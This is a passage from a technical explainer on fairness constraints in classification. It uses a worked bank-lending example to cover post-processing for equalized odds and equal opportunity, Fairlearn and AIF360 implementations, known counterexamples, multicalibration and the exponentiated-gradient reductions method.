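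Group 1 has to come down to (0.2, 0.6) from its higher curve. Hardt and colleagues show that a mixture of two thresholds is enough to reach any point in a hull. Here the bank accepts only band A with probability 0.8, and bands A to C with probability 0.2. Everyone in band A therefore gets a loan, nobody in band D does, and applicants in bands B and C have a 20% chance. The result is 360 good borrowers and 80 defaulters, exactly as when the bank overruled yes-or-no decisions. The error rates are identical, but individual applicants in group 1 have very different chances:

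| Band in group 1 | Chance of a loan, two thresholds | Chance of a loan, yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 73.3% |
| B | 20% | 73.3% |
| C | 20% | 6.7% |
| D | 0% | 6.7% |

For equalized odds, then, using the score changes who risks a random refusal in group 1 but doesn't reduce the number of errors. For equal opportunity, it reduces errors from 420 to 375 (25.0%) and removes the need for random draws. The bank keeps the threshold for group 1 and lowers the threshold for group 2 by one band. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.8, and the FPR in group 2 is 0.45 instead of 0.6 because the bank lends to the highest-scoring of the applicants it used to refuse.

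Hardt and colleagues show that one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity whenever the ROC curves are continuous. On a continuous curve, the TPR passes through every value between 0 and 1 as the threshold falls, so each group has a threshold for any TPR the bank chooses. The bank also has no reason to leave the curve. Under equalized odds, a group with a better curve must move below it to match the other group's FPR as well as its TPR, and only random draws can do that. Equal opportunity leaves the FPR free, so each group can stay on its own curve. (If a curve had a dent, mixing the thresholds on either side of the dent could still lower the loss.)

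Equalized odds also requires no random draws if the groups' ROC curves match or cross at a suitable point. A separate fixed threshold for each group then gives both groups the same true and false positive rates.

### What data the method needs

To calculate the acceptance probabilities, the bank needs the joint distribution of the model's output, the group and the label. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, this consists of eight counts. In each group, the bank counts the people who would repay and the people who would default, separating those the model accepts from those it refuses. If the model produces a score, the bank needs the distribution of scores in each group among people who would repay and among people who would default. Hardt and colleagues assume these quantities are known exactly, but a real bank has to estimate them from a sample of people whose labels it knows.

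Once the bank has fixed the rule, each new decision requires only the model's output and the applicant's group. Because the method does not use the features or change the training, it cannot recover information missing from the model's output. If the files in group 2 contained a sign of creditworthiness that the output did not reflect, no choice of acceptance probabilities could take it into account. The linear program finds the best rule derived from this particular model, which may be worse than the best rule a developer could train under the same constraint.

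The rule is also specific to one version of the model. If the supplier of a credit score changes its formula, the counts change, and the bank has to recalculate the probabilities.

### Fairlearn

The open-source Python packages Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 contain widely used implementations of the method. The implementations take different inputs and optimise different objectives.

Fairlearn calls its version ThresholdOptimizer. By default it enforces demographic parity and maximises accuracy, so a user who wants equalized odds or equal opportunity must specify it. Under equalized odds, the user can maximise either accuracy or *balanced accuracy*, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. Neither objective lets a lender set its own costs for false positives and false negatives. The error-parity package, documented in Social Foundations' *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, accepts a separate cost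 for each. It can also allow a chosen gap between the groups' rates, an option that Fairlearn offers for single-rate constraints but not for equalized odds.

For equalized odds, Fairlearn divides the range of FPRs into a grid, with a default size of 1,000. At each value it takes the lowest TPR among the groups' curves, and it then picks the value with the best objective. A group whose curve passes above the chosen point has to come down to it. Fairlearn achieves this by ignoring the score for a random share of the group and tossing a biased coin for them instead. The probability of acceptance for someone with score R is

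p_ignore × c + (1 − p_ignore) × [p₀ × 1(R > t₀) + p₁ × 1(R > t₁)]

where 1(R > t) equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold t and 0 otherwise, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of using each threshold, and c is the coin's chance of acceptance. In the bank's case, p_ignore is one third for group 1 and c is 0.2. This gives the 73.3% and 6.7% found earlier, even though the software has the full score, so an applicant in band A can lose a loan by chance. The mixture of two thresholds that Hardt and colleagues describe would produce the same error rates without exposing band A to that risk.

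Fairlearn's user guide applies equalized odds to a model that uses hospital records to predict whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. The score works best for Asian patients, whose ROC curve lies above all the others. The resulting rule ignores their scores 44.5% of the time, and in those cases it predicts a return with probability 0.511. Even an Asian patient with the lowest possible score therefore has a 23% chance of a positive prediction, and one with the highest possible score has only a 78% chance. The rule ignores 7.1% of scores for white patients and none for patients whose race is recorded as "Other".

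When only the TPR has to be equal, the rule in the same guide is much less random. Women with a score above 0.110 get a positive prediction, women between 0.096 and 0.110 get one with probability 0.371, and the rest get a negative one. Among men, the prediction is random only for scores between 0.099 and 0.104. The theory of Hardt and colleagues would allow one fixed threshold per group here, but it assumes continuous curves. A finite sample gives only separate points, so the software has to choose randomly between neighbouring thresholds to make the rates match exactly.

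These random draws can also make results hard to reproduce. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, got different results from identical runs of Fairlearn 0.13.0, although every underlying classifier had a fixed random seed. ThresholdOptimizer makes its own draws when it predicts, so it needs a separate seed at that step. After Narla supplied one, repeated runs gave the same value for every metric.

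### AIF360

AIF360 solves the linear program for yes-or-no decisions and two groups. IBM's code in *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) builds on earlier work by Geoff Pleiss and uses the four acceptance probabilities as variables. It minimises FPR − TPR, summed over the two groups, rather than the number of errors. Under equalized odds, this amounts to maximising balanced accuracy. The objective gives both groups equal weight whatever their size and doesn't account for how common each label is.

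This makes no difference for the bank, because it has nearly as many defaulters as good borrowers and both objectives lead to (0.2, 0.6). Suppose instead that only 150 of the 1,500 applicants would repay, while the model's error rates stay the same. AIF360 would still return (0.2, 0.6), which would now refuse 60 good borrowers and accept 270 defaulters. A program that minimised errors would refuse everyone, making 150 errors instead of 330. Whether that would be better is debatable, but a user comparing the accuracy of two packages should know that they may optimise different objectives.

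AIF360 shuffles a batch of applicants and overturns a fixed number of decisions, rounded down, rather than drawing separately for each applicant. If the bank submits all of group 1 together, the code overturns 149 of the 560 acceptances and 29 of the 440 refusals. If the bank submits applicants one at a time, as it might for live decisions, both numbers round down to zero and the code never changes a decision.

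An older version of the program, in IBM's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.postprocessing.eq_odds_postprocessing* (2018), contains an error in the fairness constraint, which divides by a group's share of the population instead of the group's base rate. For the bank, this version would require the TPR in group 1 to be four thirds of the TPR in group 2. The original TPRs of 0.8 and 0.6 already meet that condition, so the constraint would not require the program to close the gap between them. The newer code divides by the base rate, so anyone who relies on results from AIF360 should check which version produced them.

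### More constraints and more classes

Later methods also adjust a finished model but handle more complicated problems. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) call Hardt and colleagues' method the seminal work on adjusting outputs, and list several successors that also use linear programs or related optimisation.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, start from the same ROC hulls but allow each group its own point, as long as the groups' rates differ by no more than a chosen amount. This lets them enforce approximate versions of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once, although the exact versions are generally incompatible.

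Predictive parity causes a difficulty, because the PPV is a ratio and the problem is no longer a linear program. Jiang and Dobriban get around this by fixing a target value q for the PPV. The requirement that a group's PPV be at most q + δ/2, for example, then becomes

p × TPR ≤ (q + δ/2) × [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

where p is the group's base rate and δ the permitted gap. With q fixed, this is linear in the TPR and FPR. They solve one linear program for each q on a grid and keep the best solution. Since many rules can put a group at the same point, they also look for the one that changes the fewest of the original decisions. On the COMPAS data and on American census data, their method satisfied approximate versions of all three criteria simultaneously.

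Other methods allow more than two labels, as when a model assigns people to one of ten occupations. Equalized odds then restricts how often each group receives each possible prediction for each true label. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, express this as 16 inequalities for two groups and two labels, or 400 if there are ten labels. The problem is still a linear program, but it covers every possible set of features. To make it manageable, they add a small reward for spreading probability over several predictions, which turns the solution into a smooth formula with one adjustable weight per inequality. The same framework can limit how often a model declines to make a prediction, or how often a new model disagrees with an old one. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) also uses a linear program with a separate set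 of probabilities for each group, and obtains equalized odds as a special case.

Some recent methods no longer need to know a person's group when they make a decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, estimate from the features how likely a person is to belong to each group, and correct the model's probabilities accordingly. For demographic parity, the corrected value for class i is

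βᵢ(x) = ηᵢ(x) + Σₐ λᵢₐ × [1 − pₐ(x) / ωₐ]

Here ηᵢ(x) is the probability that a person with features x belongs to class i, pₐ(x) is the probability of belonging to group a, and ωₐ is the group's share of the population. The weights λᵢₐ are chosen to satisfy the constraint. If the features carry no information about group membership, pₐ(x) equals ωₐ and the correction disappears. Apart from a similar smoothing step, the rule predicts the class with the highest corrected value. Equalized odds leads to a rule of the same kind with different corrections. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these corrections to several protected attributes at once, such as race and sex, with separate terms for the TPR and the FPR.

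However, these methods need the features, or estimates based on them, for every decision. A lender that knows only a purchased score and the applicant's group can't use them, although it could use the original method. The methods still leave the underlying model unchanged, which matters when a developer can't retrain it. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies one of them, LinearPost, to closed language models, whose internal parameters users cannot access. LinearPost uses a linear program to find a decision rule based on the estimated probability of each combination of group and label. On BiasBios, a data set with many classes, the paper equalises only the TPRs, because enforcing full equalized odds would have required more computation.

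## When post-processing is optimal and when it fails

Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is Bayes-optimal, post-processing loses no accuracy compared with a method that retrains the model, even though it ignores the features. But in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which post-processing does no better than a coin toss, even though an accurate classifier with equal error rates exists.

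### The optimality theorem

Let R be the Bayes-optimal score based on an applicant's features and group. Hardt and colleagues show that, for any loss, some rule derived from R and the applicant's group is at least as good as every other classifier that satisfies equalized odds, including classifiers that use all the features. The same is true of equal opportunity, demographic parity and any other criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of the decision, the group and the label.

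The proof takes any classifier f that satisfies the criterion and turns it into a rule that doesn't need the applicant's features:

1. Note the applicant's score r and group a.
2. Draw a file at random from all the people in group a with score r.
3. Give the applicant the decision that f would make on that file.

The new rule uses only r, a and chance, so it is a derived predictor. It has the same error rates as f because everyone in group a with score r has the same probability of repaying, whatever else is on file. Among these people, f accepts future repayers and future defaulters at the same rate. Replacing their files with random ones from the same set therefore leaves the TPR, the FPR and the loss unchanged. If f is the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds, the new rule is equally good.

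For example, suppose 100 applicants in group 1 have a score of 0.7, and 60 of them are salaried and 40 are self-employed. If the score is Bayes-optimal, 70% of each type repay. A classifier that accepts only the salaried applicants lends to 42 people who repay and 18 who default. Accepting each of the 100 with probability 0.6 gives the same numbers on average.

Now suppose that 80% of the salaried applicants repay, but only 55% of the self-employed. The score of 0.7 is still calibrated, since 70 of the 100 repay, but it is no longer Bayes-optimal. Accepting the salaried applicants yields 48 good loans and 12 defaults, while accepting 60 people at random still yields 42 and 18. Calibration within groups is therefore not enough for the theorem. Among people with the same score and group, the features must contain no further information about who will repay.

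Drawing random files is only a step in the proof that a good derived rule exists. In practice, the bank can skip it and find the best derived rule using the thresholds described in the previous section.

The theorem assumes that the rule can use the applicant's group. If it can't, the bank has to estimate group membership from the features, as some later methods in the previous section do. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) proves that adjusting the Bayes-optimal score in this way still gives the best classifier that meets the constraint, under a technical condition that adding a little random noise can satisfy. The bank then needs good group estimates as well as an accurate score.

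### Scores that are nearly optimal

No bank knows the true probabilities, so Hardt and colleagues also ask how much it loses by using an estimated score. They compare the two scores at the same threshold and note how far apart the TPRs and FPRs are in each group. Let d be the largest difference at any threshold. The best equalized-odds rule derived from the estimated score then satisfies

expected loss ≤ lowest possible expected loss + 2√2 × d

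where the lowest possible loss is that of the best equalized-odds classifier of any kind. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. If d is 0.02 and each error costs 1, the bank makes at most 5.7 percentage points more errors than necessary.

To see why a small d is enough, suppose the bank takes the thresholds that would be best for the true probabilities and applies them to its estimated score. Each group's TPR and FPR move by at most d. The two groups may now be at different points, but both can reach a common point where the FPR is at most d higher than before and the TPR at most d lower, so the loss rises only slightly. Hardt and colleagues measure these shifts as straight-line distances on the graph, which leads to the factor 2√2.

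The bound assumes a bounded loss, and the factor 2√2 applies when the loss from any mistake is at most 1. The bound leaves out the error added when the bank estimates its score distributions from a sample.

A small d is sufficient but not necessary. If a bank squared every Bayes-optimal score, d could be large, but applicants would stay in the same order, so squaring the thresholds too would give the same decisions.

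More seriously, the bank can't calculate d without knowing the true probabilities. *Classification* points out that the number of possible files grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million files, and a bank with 1,500 past applicants has seen almost none of them. It has to rely on a learning algorithm to estimate the probabilities for the rest, with no guarantee that the estimates are close to the true values.

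### When the model gives only yes or no

The first example of Woodworth and colleagues shows what can go wrong when post-processing starts from decisions instead of a score. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, and knows each applicant's group and whether they have a clean payment record. Group 1 contains 95% of the repayers and group 2 contains 95% of the defaulters, so group alone predicts repayment with 95% accuracy. The payment record predicts it with 90% accuracy in both groups.

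| Group | Payment record | Would repay | Would default | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 855 | 5 | 0.994 |
| 1 | Not clean | 95 | 45 | 0.679 |
| 2 | Clean | 45 | 95 | 0.321 |
| 2 | Not clean | 5 | 855 | 0.006 |

The most accurate classifier accepts everyone whose probability of repaying is above one half. It therefore accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, whatever their payment record. It makes 100 errors, an error rate of 5%, but its TPR and FPR are both 1 in group 1 and both 0 in group 2.

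Post-processing can't repair this classifier. Its decision is the same for everyone in a group, so a derived rule can't distinguish clean records from bad ones. It can only set each group's chance of a loan. Equalized odds requires those chances to be equal, so every applicant has the same chance whether or not they would repay, and any such rule is wrong half the time. Equal opportunity leads to the same result, because equal TPRs also require equal chances here.

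A much better classifier accepts everyone with a clean record and ignores the group. Its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.1 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It makes 200 errors, an error rate of 10%.

The lender could have found this rule by post-processing the probabilities instead of the decisions. With thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2, it accepts exactly the people with clean records. The probabilities in the table are the Bayes-optimal score, so by the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, no equalized-odds classifier can have an error rate below 10%. The lender missed this rule because it applied a single threshold of one half before correcting for group.

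In Woodworth and colleagues' general version of the example, the group disagrees with the label with probability ε and the payment record disagrees with it with probability 2ε, for any ε between 0 and 1/4. As ε shrinks, the payment-record rule's error rate approaches zero, while the corrected classifier's stays at 50%.

The same thing can happen with a model that outputs a number, if training doesn't push that number towards a probability. Squared loss does push it there, because the average of (R − Y)² is smallest when R is the true probability. But with labels coded as −1 and 1, the output that minimises the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is the more likely label. In the lender's case that label again matches the group, so post-processing again yields a constant rule.

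Woodworth and colleagues prove that correcting a yes-or-no classifier for equalized odds raises its error rate by at most the larger of its TPR and FPR gaps between groups. For the lender this gap is 1, so the bound does not limit the increase. The bank in the earlier sections had a gap of 0.2, and its error rate rose by only 8 percentage points.

### When the family of models is too narrow

Keeping the score doesn't always help. Woodworth and colleagues use the same population in their second example and train with squared loss, but they allow the model only one input. Such limits are common in practice because simple models need less data and are easier to explain.

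The lender can now choose between two scores. A score based on the group is 0.95 for group 1 and 0.05 for group 2, with an average squared loss of 0.0475. A score based on the payment record is 0.9 for a clean record and 0.1 otherwise, with an average squared loss of 0.09. Training minimises the loss, so it produces the score based on the group.

This score is calibrated within both groups, but it has only one value in each, so thresholds can't separate people with clean records from the rest. Post-processing again treats everyone alike and has a 50% error rate. The near-optimality bound doesn't rule this out, because d is 0.9 here and the bound exceeds 1. A developer who required equal error rates during training would have rejected the group-based score and chosen the payment record, which has a 10% error rate.

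Capping the total size of a linear model's weights, a common way to keep models simple, can have the same effect. Suppose the group matches the label 90% of the time, the payment record matches it 80% of the time, and the absolute values of the weights may sum to at most 0.3. Training then puts all the weight on the group. After correction, the squared loss is 0.25, the same as for a constant score of one half. A score based on the payment record would have had a loss of about 0.18.

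The restriction causes the failure. In the original example, a linear model that could freely use both inputs would reproduce the four probabilities in the table exactly, and post-processing would work. Removing the protected attribute from the inputs would also help, because it would leave only the payment record. But this would fail if the lender also had a postcode that predicted repayment almost as well as the group did, because the trained model would use the postcode instead.

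### A weaker requirement than Bayes-optimality

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, take Woodworth and colleagues' first example as a reason to post-process scores rather than decisions. They argue that the score is good enough for this if it is *multicalibrated*, a condition stronger than calibration within groups but weaker than Bayes-optimality.

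The condition depends on a chosen family of classifiers. Among people with a score of 0.7, for example, about 70% must repay within each group, among those each classifier accepts, and among those it accepts in each group. The lender's group-based score fails the condition if the family includes the rule "accept clean records". Everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.95, but 99.4% of those with clean records repay, compared with 67.9% of the others.

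Globus-Harris and colleagues show that post-processing a score that passes the test gives nearly the same accuracy as the best classifier in the family that satisfies the fairness constraint. They prove this for limits on differences in FPR and explain how to extend it to other criteria. When groups overlap, as those defined by race and sex do, the score has to meet a further calibration condition.

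This guarantee is weaker than Hardt and colleagues' theorem, because it holds only relative to classifiers in the chosen family. But a developer can learn such a score with about as much data and computation as training one classifier under a fairness constraint. The developer can then use the same score for many constraints, and so can tighten or relax a limit later without retraining.

The guarantee also requires very precise calibration. The extra error is at most 5α + 4√α, where α is an upper bound on the average mismatch between scores and repayment rates. Even with α = 0.0001, the bound allows an error rate about 4 percentage points higher.

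In an experiment on Pennsylvania census data, Globus-Harris and colleagues post-processed gradient-boosted trees (a model that adds up many small decision trees), which aren't guaranteed to be multicalibrated. They limited the difference between each group's FPR and the overall FPR to 0.01, after weighting it by the group's share of the population with Y = 0. The largest weighted difference was 0.0098, and the overall error rate was 19.9%. This suggests that the method can work with standard models, although another classifier might have met the limit with fewer errors.

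### What decides the matter in practice

A developer can easily avoid the first kind of failure by keeping the score until the correction is done, but some software makes this harder. According to Fairlearn's documentation, versions before 0.7 used only the output of a model's "predict" method, which for a classifier is normally a yes-or-no decision. One of the developers noted in a GitHub code review that the method works less well on such decisions than on real-valued scores. For some examples, the team had already written extra code to pass on probabilities instead. Version 0.7 let users choose the output but kept "predict" as the default for the time being. AIF360's implementation also starts from yes-or-no decisions. A lender that buys only decisions from a supplier cannot recover the scores, and should ask for them before it tries to equalise error rates.

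It is harder to know whether a score is close enough to Bayes-optimal. Checking calibration by group is not enough. *Classification* reports that a random forest trained on census data from California, Texas and Florida was well calibrated for the three largest racial groups, but the lender's useless group-based score would pass the same check. A better test is whether any feature still predicts repayment among people with the same score and group. If salaried applicants with a score of 0.7 repay more often than self-employed ones, the score omits information that a retrained model could use. Passing this test for a few features doesn't prove that the score is optimal.

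Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, developers must take equal error rates into account during training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found no sign of the counterexamples in tabular data, probably because methods such as gradient boosting come close to the Bayes-optimal score there. They did not test images or text. The case for changing the training is therefore strongest when a developer has to use a simple model. For example, if a lender may use only a few inputs, post-processing may not be able to give a model built on the most accurate inputs equal error rates across groups while keeping it accurate.

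## The reductions approach: training under fairness constraints

Agarwal and colleagues found a way to account for equal error rates during training using existing learning algorithms, so developers don't have to design a new one for every fairness criterion and kind of model. Their method trains a series of classifiers on the same examples, changes the penalties for particular mistakes from one run to the next, and combines the classifiers. The learning algorithm must accept a separate penalty for each possible decision on each example, which is called *cost-sensitive classification*, but it does not have to be given any information about groups or fairness. The method is a *reduction* because it turns an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones.

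### Fairness criteria as linear inequalities

For equal opportunity, the method compares each group's TPR with the overall TPR, which counts all repayers together. Each group a contributes two inequalities:

TPR in group a − overall TPR ≤ ε

overall TPR − TPR in group a ≤ ε

ε is the *slack*. If ε is 0, the TPRs must be equal, and a larger ε permits a gap. Equalized odds adds the same two inequalities for each group's FPR, so two groups give eight inequalities instead of four.

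Agarwal and colleagues write all such criteria in the form

Mμ(h) ≤ c

where h is the classifier, μ(h) is a list of averages, M is a matrix of fixed coefficients and c is the list of slacks. For equal opportunity at the bank, μ(h) consists of the TPR in group 1, the TPR in group 2 and the overall TPR. The four rows of M are (1, 0, −1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), one for each inequality.

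Every entry of μ(h) is an average over a set of people. The quantity being averaged may depend on the classifier's decisions, but the set may not. TPRs meet this condition because the 200 repayers in group 2 are the same people whatever the bank decides. Demographic parity and equal overall accuracy also meet it because they average over whole groups. Predictive parity does not, because the PPV is an average over the people the classifier accepts, and a different classifier accepts different people. Calibration also fails because it averages over the people who receive a given prediction.

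The condition matters because the method mixes classifiers. Suppose one classifier accepts 100 people in group 1, of whom 90 repay, and 10 people in group 2, of whom 9 repay. A second accepts 10 people in group 1, of whom 5 repay, and 100 people in group 2, of whom 50 repay. The first has a PPV of 0.9 in both groups, and the second has a PPV of 0.5 in both. But if the bank tosses a coin to choose between them, 86% of the people it accepts in group 1 repay, compared with 54% in group 2. By contrast, if two classifiers each have equal TPRs across groups, so does every mixture of them.

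The slack limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the slack if one is above the overall rate and the other below it. With only two groups, the gap can reach this maximum only when both contain the same number of people with the relevant label. The bank has 600 repayers in group 1 and 200 in group 2, so the overall TPR is closer to group 1's, and a slack of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 0.067. A developer who needs every pair of groups to be within 0.05 can set the slack to 0.025.

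### Why the method mixes classifiers

The method produces a *randomised classifier*, a set of trained classifiers with a probability for each. For every applicant, the bank draws one classifier at random using these probabilities and follows its decision. The randomised classifier's error rate, TPR and FPR are the averages of the individual classifiers' rates, weighted by the same probabilities.

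A single deterministic classifier often cannot equalise error rates exactly. Woodworth and colleagues describe a sample with two people of a given label in one group and three in the other. A single classifier can accept none, half or all of the first set and none, one third, two thirds or all of the second, so the rates can match only at 0 or 1. Choosing between two classifiers by coin toss can achieve a rate of 1/2 in both groups.

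Mixing classifiers can also reduce errors when some slack is available. Suppose the bank's features are the applicant's group and score band, from A to D, and the family of classifiers contains every rule based on them. The most accurate rule is still to accept bands A and B in both groups, with 340 errors. With a slack of 0.05, the most accurate single rule that meets the constraint is the one produced by post-processing the score, which also accepts band C in group 2. It raises the TPR there from 0.6 to 0.8 and makes 375 errors. The bank can expect fewer errors if it uses this rule two thirds of the time and the original rule one third of the time. The TPR in group 2 is then 0.733, exactly 0.05 below the overall rate of 0.783, and the expected number of errors is 363.

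### From constraints to costs

To find the best mixture, Agarwal and colleagues combine the error rate and the constraints in one formula, called the *Lagrangian*:

L(Q, λ) = error rate of Q + Σₖ λₖ × (left-hand side of inequality k − slack k)

Q is the mixture, and each *multiplier* λₖ is zero or positive. The multiplier sets the penalty for violating constraint k. The constraint has no effect when λₖ is zero, but a high λₖ makes even a small violation count for more than many errors.

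For fixed multipliers, the formula splits into separate costs for each example. The TPR in a group is the number of repayers accepted divided by the number of repayers, so accepting one more repayer raises it by a fixed amount. The same is true of the overall TPR. Multiplying these amounts by the prices and adding them to the ordinary cost of an error gives, for a person in group a with label y,

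cost of refusing = 1 if y = 1, and 0 if y = 0

cost of accepting = (0 if y = 1, and 1 if y = 0) + λ(a,y) / p(a,y) − Σ λ(a′,y) / p(y)

where the sum runs over all groups a′. The share of the sample in group a with label y is p(a,y), and the share with label y in any group is p(y). The *net multiplier* λ(a,y) is the price for a rate above the overall rate minus the price for a rate below it. It is negative if the method is trying to raise the group's rate. For equal opportunity, all net multipliers for y = 0 are zero.

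At the bank, repayers in group 1 make up 0.4 of the sample and repayers in group 2 make up 0.133, or 0.533 together. Suppose the net multiplier is −0.05 for repayers in group 2 and zero for repayers in group 1. The cost of accepting a repayer is then

group 2: −0.05/0.133 + 0.05/0.533 = −0.281

group 1: 0.05/0.533 = 0.094

A negative cost is a reward. To train an ordinary classifier, the method gives each example a weight equal to the difference between its two costs:

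| | Cost of refusing | Cost of accepting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers in group 1 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.906 |
| Repayers in group 2 | 1 | −0.281 | 1.281 |
| Defaulters in either group | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Refusing a repayer in group 2 now counts as 1.281 errors, while refusing one in group 1 counts as 0.906. The total weight of all 800 repayers is still 800, so the multiplier only shifts weight between the groups. If the multipliers are so large that accepting a repayer counts as a larger error than refusing one, the method reverses the label and trains the classifier to refuse that person.

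A weight of 1.281 isn't enough to change the bank's decisions. Band C in group 2 contains 40 repayers and 75 defaulters, and 40 × 1.281 is about 51, which is less than 75. The band becomes worth accepting when the weight exceeds 75/40, or 1.875, which corresponds to a net multiplier of −0.156. At exactly this value, accepting and refusing the band give the same weighted error, so the bank can mix the two rules without increasing it. The multiplier also shows how much the constraint raises the error rate. Around the solution with a slack of 0.05, each additional percentage point of slack lowers the error rate by 0.156 percentage points.

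A lender whose two kinds of mistake have different costs can use the same method by replacing the 1s in the formulas with its own costs, scaled so that none exceeds 1.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

The right multipliers are unknown in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues find them by treating the problem as a game between two players. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) calls these players the learner and the auditor. The learner chooses a mixture of classifiers to minimise the Lagrangian, which favours few errors and small violations. The auditor chooses the multipliers to maximise it, which favours large multipliers on whichever constraints the learner violates.

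The auditor could increase the penalty for a violated constraint without limit by raising its multiplier, so the method caps the sum of the multipliers at a number B. The auditor's best response to a given mixture is to put all of B on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if the mixture meets every constraint. The learner's best response to given multipliers is a single classifier, found by training once with the costs above.

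Because the Lagrangian is linear in both the mixture's probabilities and the multipliers, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. If the cap on the multipliers is high enough, the learner's mixture at equilibrium makes the fewest errors of any mixture that satisfies the constraints.

### The algorithm step by step

The main algorithm, *exponentiated gradient*, looks for this equilibrium over many rounds. The user chooses the cap B, a step size η and a tolerance ν. The algorithm keeps a running number θₖ for each constraint and proceeds as follows:

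1. Set every θₖ to 0.
2. Calculate the multipliers as λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), where the sum runs over all constraints.
3. Convert the multipliers into costs and train a classifier.
4. Form a mixture that gives equal probability to each round's classifier so far, and average the multipliers over the same rounds.
5. Calculate how much the auditor could gain by changing the average multipliers while the mixture stays the same, and how much the learner could gain by changing the mixture while the average multipliers stay the same. If neither gain exceeds ν, stop and return the mixture.
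6. Otherwise, add η × (violation − slack) to each θₖ, using the latest classifier's violations, and return to step 2.

The exponential in step 2 makes the multipliers rise quickly for constraints that the classifiers keep violating. The 1 in the denominator lets all the multipliers fall towards zero if the classifiers meet every constraint by a margin. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the first classifier is always the ordinary one, because the multipliers for being above and below the overall rate start out equal and cancel. Step 5 requires another training run to find the learner's best response to the average multipliers.

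The algorithm returns a mixture because the latest classifier may overshoot. If one round's classifier favours group 1 and the next favours group 2, neither may be acceptable alone, but their average can be. Over many rounds, the updates give the auditor nearly the same payoff as the best fixed multipliers, which is enough to bring the averages close to equilibrium.

Here is a run for the bank with exact equal opportunity, B = 1, η = 1 and ν = 0.01:

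| Round | Net multiplier, group 1 | Net multiplier, group 2 | Weight of repayers, group 1 | Weight of repayers, group 2 | Bands accepted in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.020 | −0.060 | 0.875 | 1.374 | A, B |
| 3 | 0.039 | −0.119 | 0.752 | 1.745 | A, B |
| 4 | 0.058 | −0.178 | 0.630 | 2.109 | A, B, C |

In every round, the classifier accepts bands A and B in group 1. In the first three rounds, the TPR in group 2 is 0.15 below the overall rate and the TPR in group 1 is 0.05 above it, so the multipliers grow. In round 4, the weight in group 2 exceeds 1.875 and the classifier starts to accept band C. Both TPRs are now 0.8, which satisfies the constraints, so the multipliers stop changing and all later rounds return the same classifier.

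The algorithm stops after round 37, when the original rule has a probability of 3/37 and the new rule 34/37. The mixture's TPR is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.784 in group 2, and its error rate is 24.8%. The new rule alone equalises the TPRs exactly, with an error rate of 25.0%. It matches the post-processed rule because the bank has no features in this example beyond the score band and the group.

### Guarantees and the number of rounds

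Agarwal and colleagues prove two bounds for the returned mixture on the training sample, provided some mixture meets the constraints. Its error rate exceeds that of the best such mixture by at most 2ν, and it violates no constraint by more than its slack plus (1 + 2ν)/B. In the bank's run, the second bound is 1.02, which is too loose to guarantee anything, although the actual violation is only 0.012. To guarantee a violation of at most 0.01 with the same tolerance, the bank would need B = 102. Boubekraoui and colleagues use B = 20, which guarantees a violation of at most about 0.05. The bounds are looser for new applicants because of sampling error.

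A higher cap can require many more rounds. After t rounds, the larger of the two possible gains is at most

B log(|K| + 1) / (ηt) + ηρ²B

The first term falls as the algorithm runs, while the second depends on the step size. With η = ν/(2ρ²B), both terms are at most ν/2 after

4ρ²B² log(|K| + 1) / ν²

rounds, so the algorithm must have stopped by then. The symbols have the following meanings:

- ρ is the largest amount, after subtracting the slack, by which any single classifier in the family can miss a constraint in either direction. For equalized odds it is at most 2.
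- B is the cap on the sum of the multipliers.
- |K| is the number of inequalities, and the logarithm is natural.
- ν is the tolerance in the stopping rule.

For the bank, ρ is 0.75 and |K| is 4, so the bound is about 36,000 rounds with B = 1 and 377 million with B = 102. Training a model that many times is impractical, but the bound covers the worst case, and the bank's run took 37 rounds. That run used a much larger step size than the bound assumes, so the theory did not guarantee that it would succeed. The stopping rule checks for success directly by measuring the possible gains. The number of constraints has little effect on the bound, because going from four to eight raises the logarithm only from 1.6 to 2.2.

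### Grid search

Some users need a single classifier that always gives the same answer for the same file. For them, Agarwal and colleagues propose *grid search*, which replaces the game with a fixed grid of multipliers. It trains one classifier for each multiplier, and the user chooses the classifier with the best balance of errors and gaps.

For equal opportunity with two groups, the grid has only one dimension. The total weight of repayers stays constant, so the increase in one group determines the decrease in the other. At the bank, raising the weight of each repayer in group 2 by 0.3 lowers the weight of each repayer in group 1 by 0.1. Any weight between 1.875 and 3.33 for repayers in group 2 produces the rule with equal TPRs, so even a coarse grid would find it.

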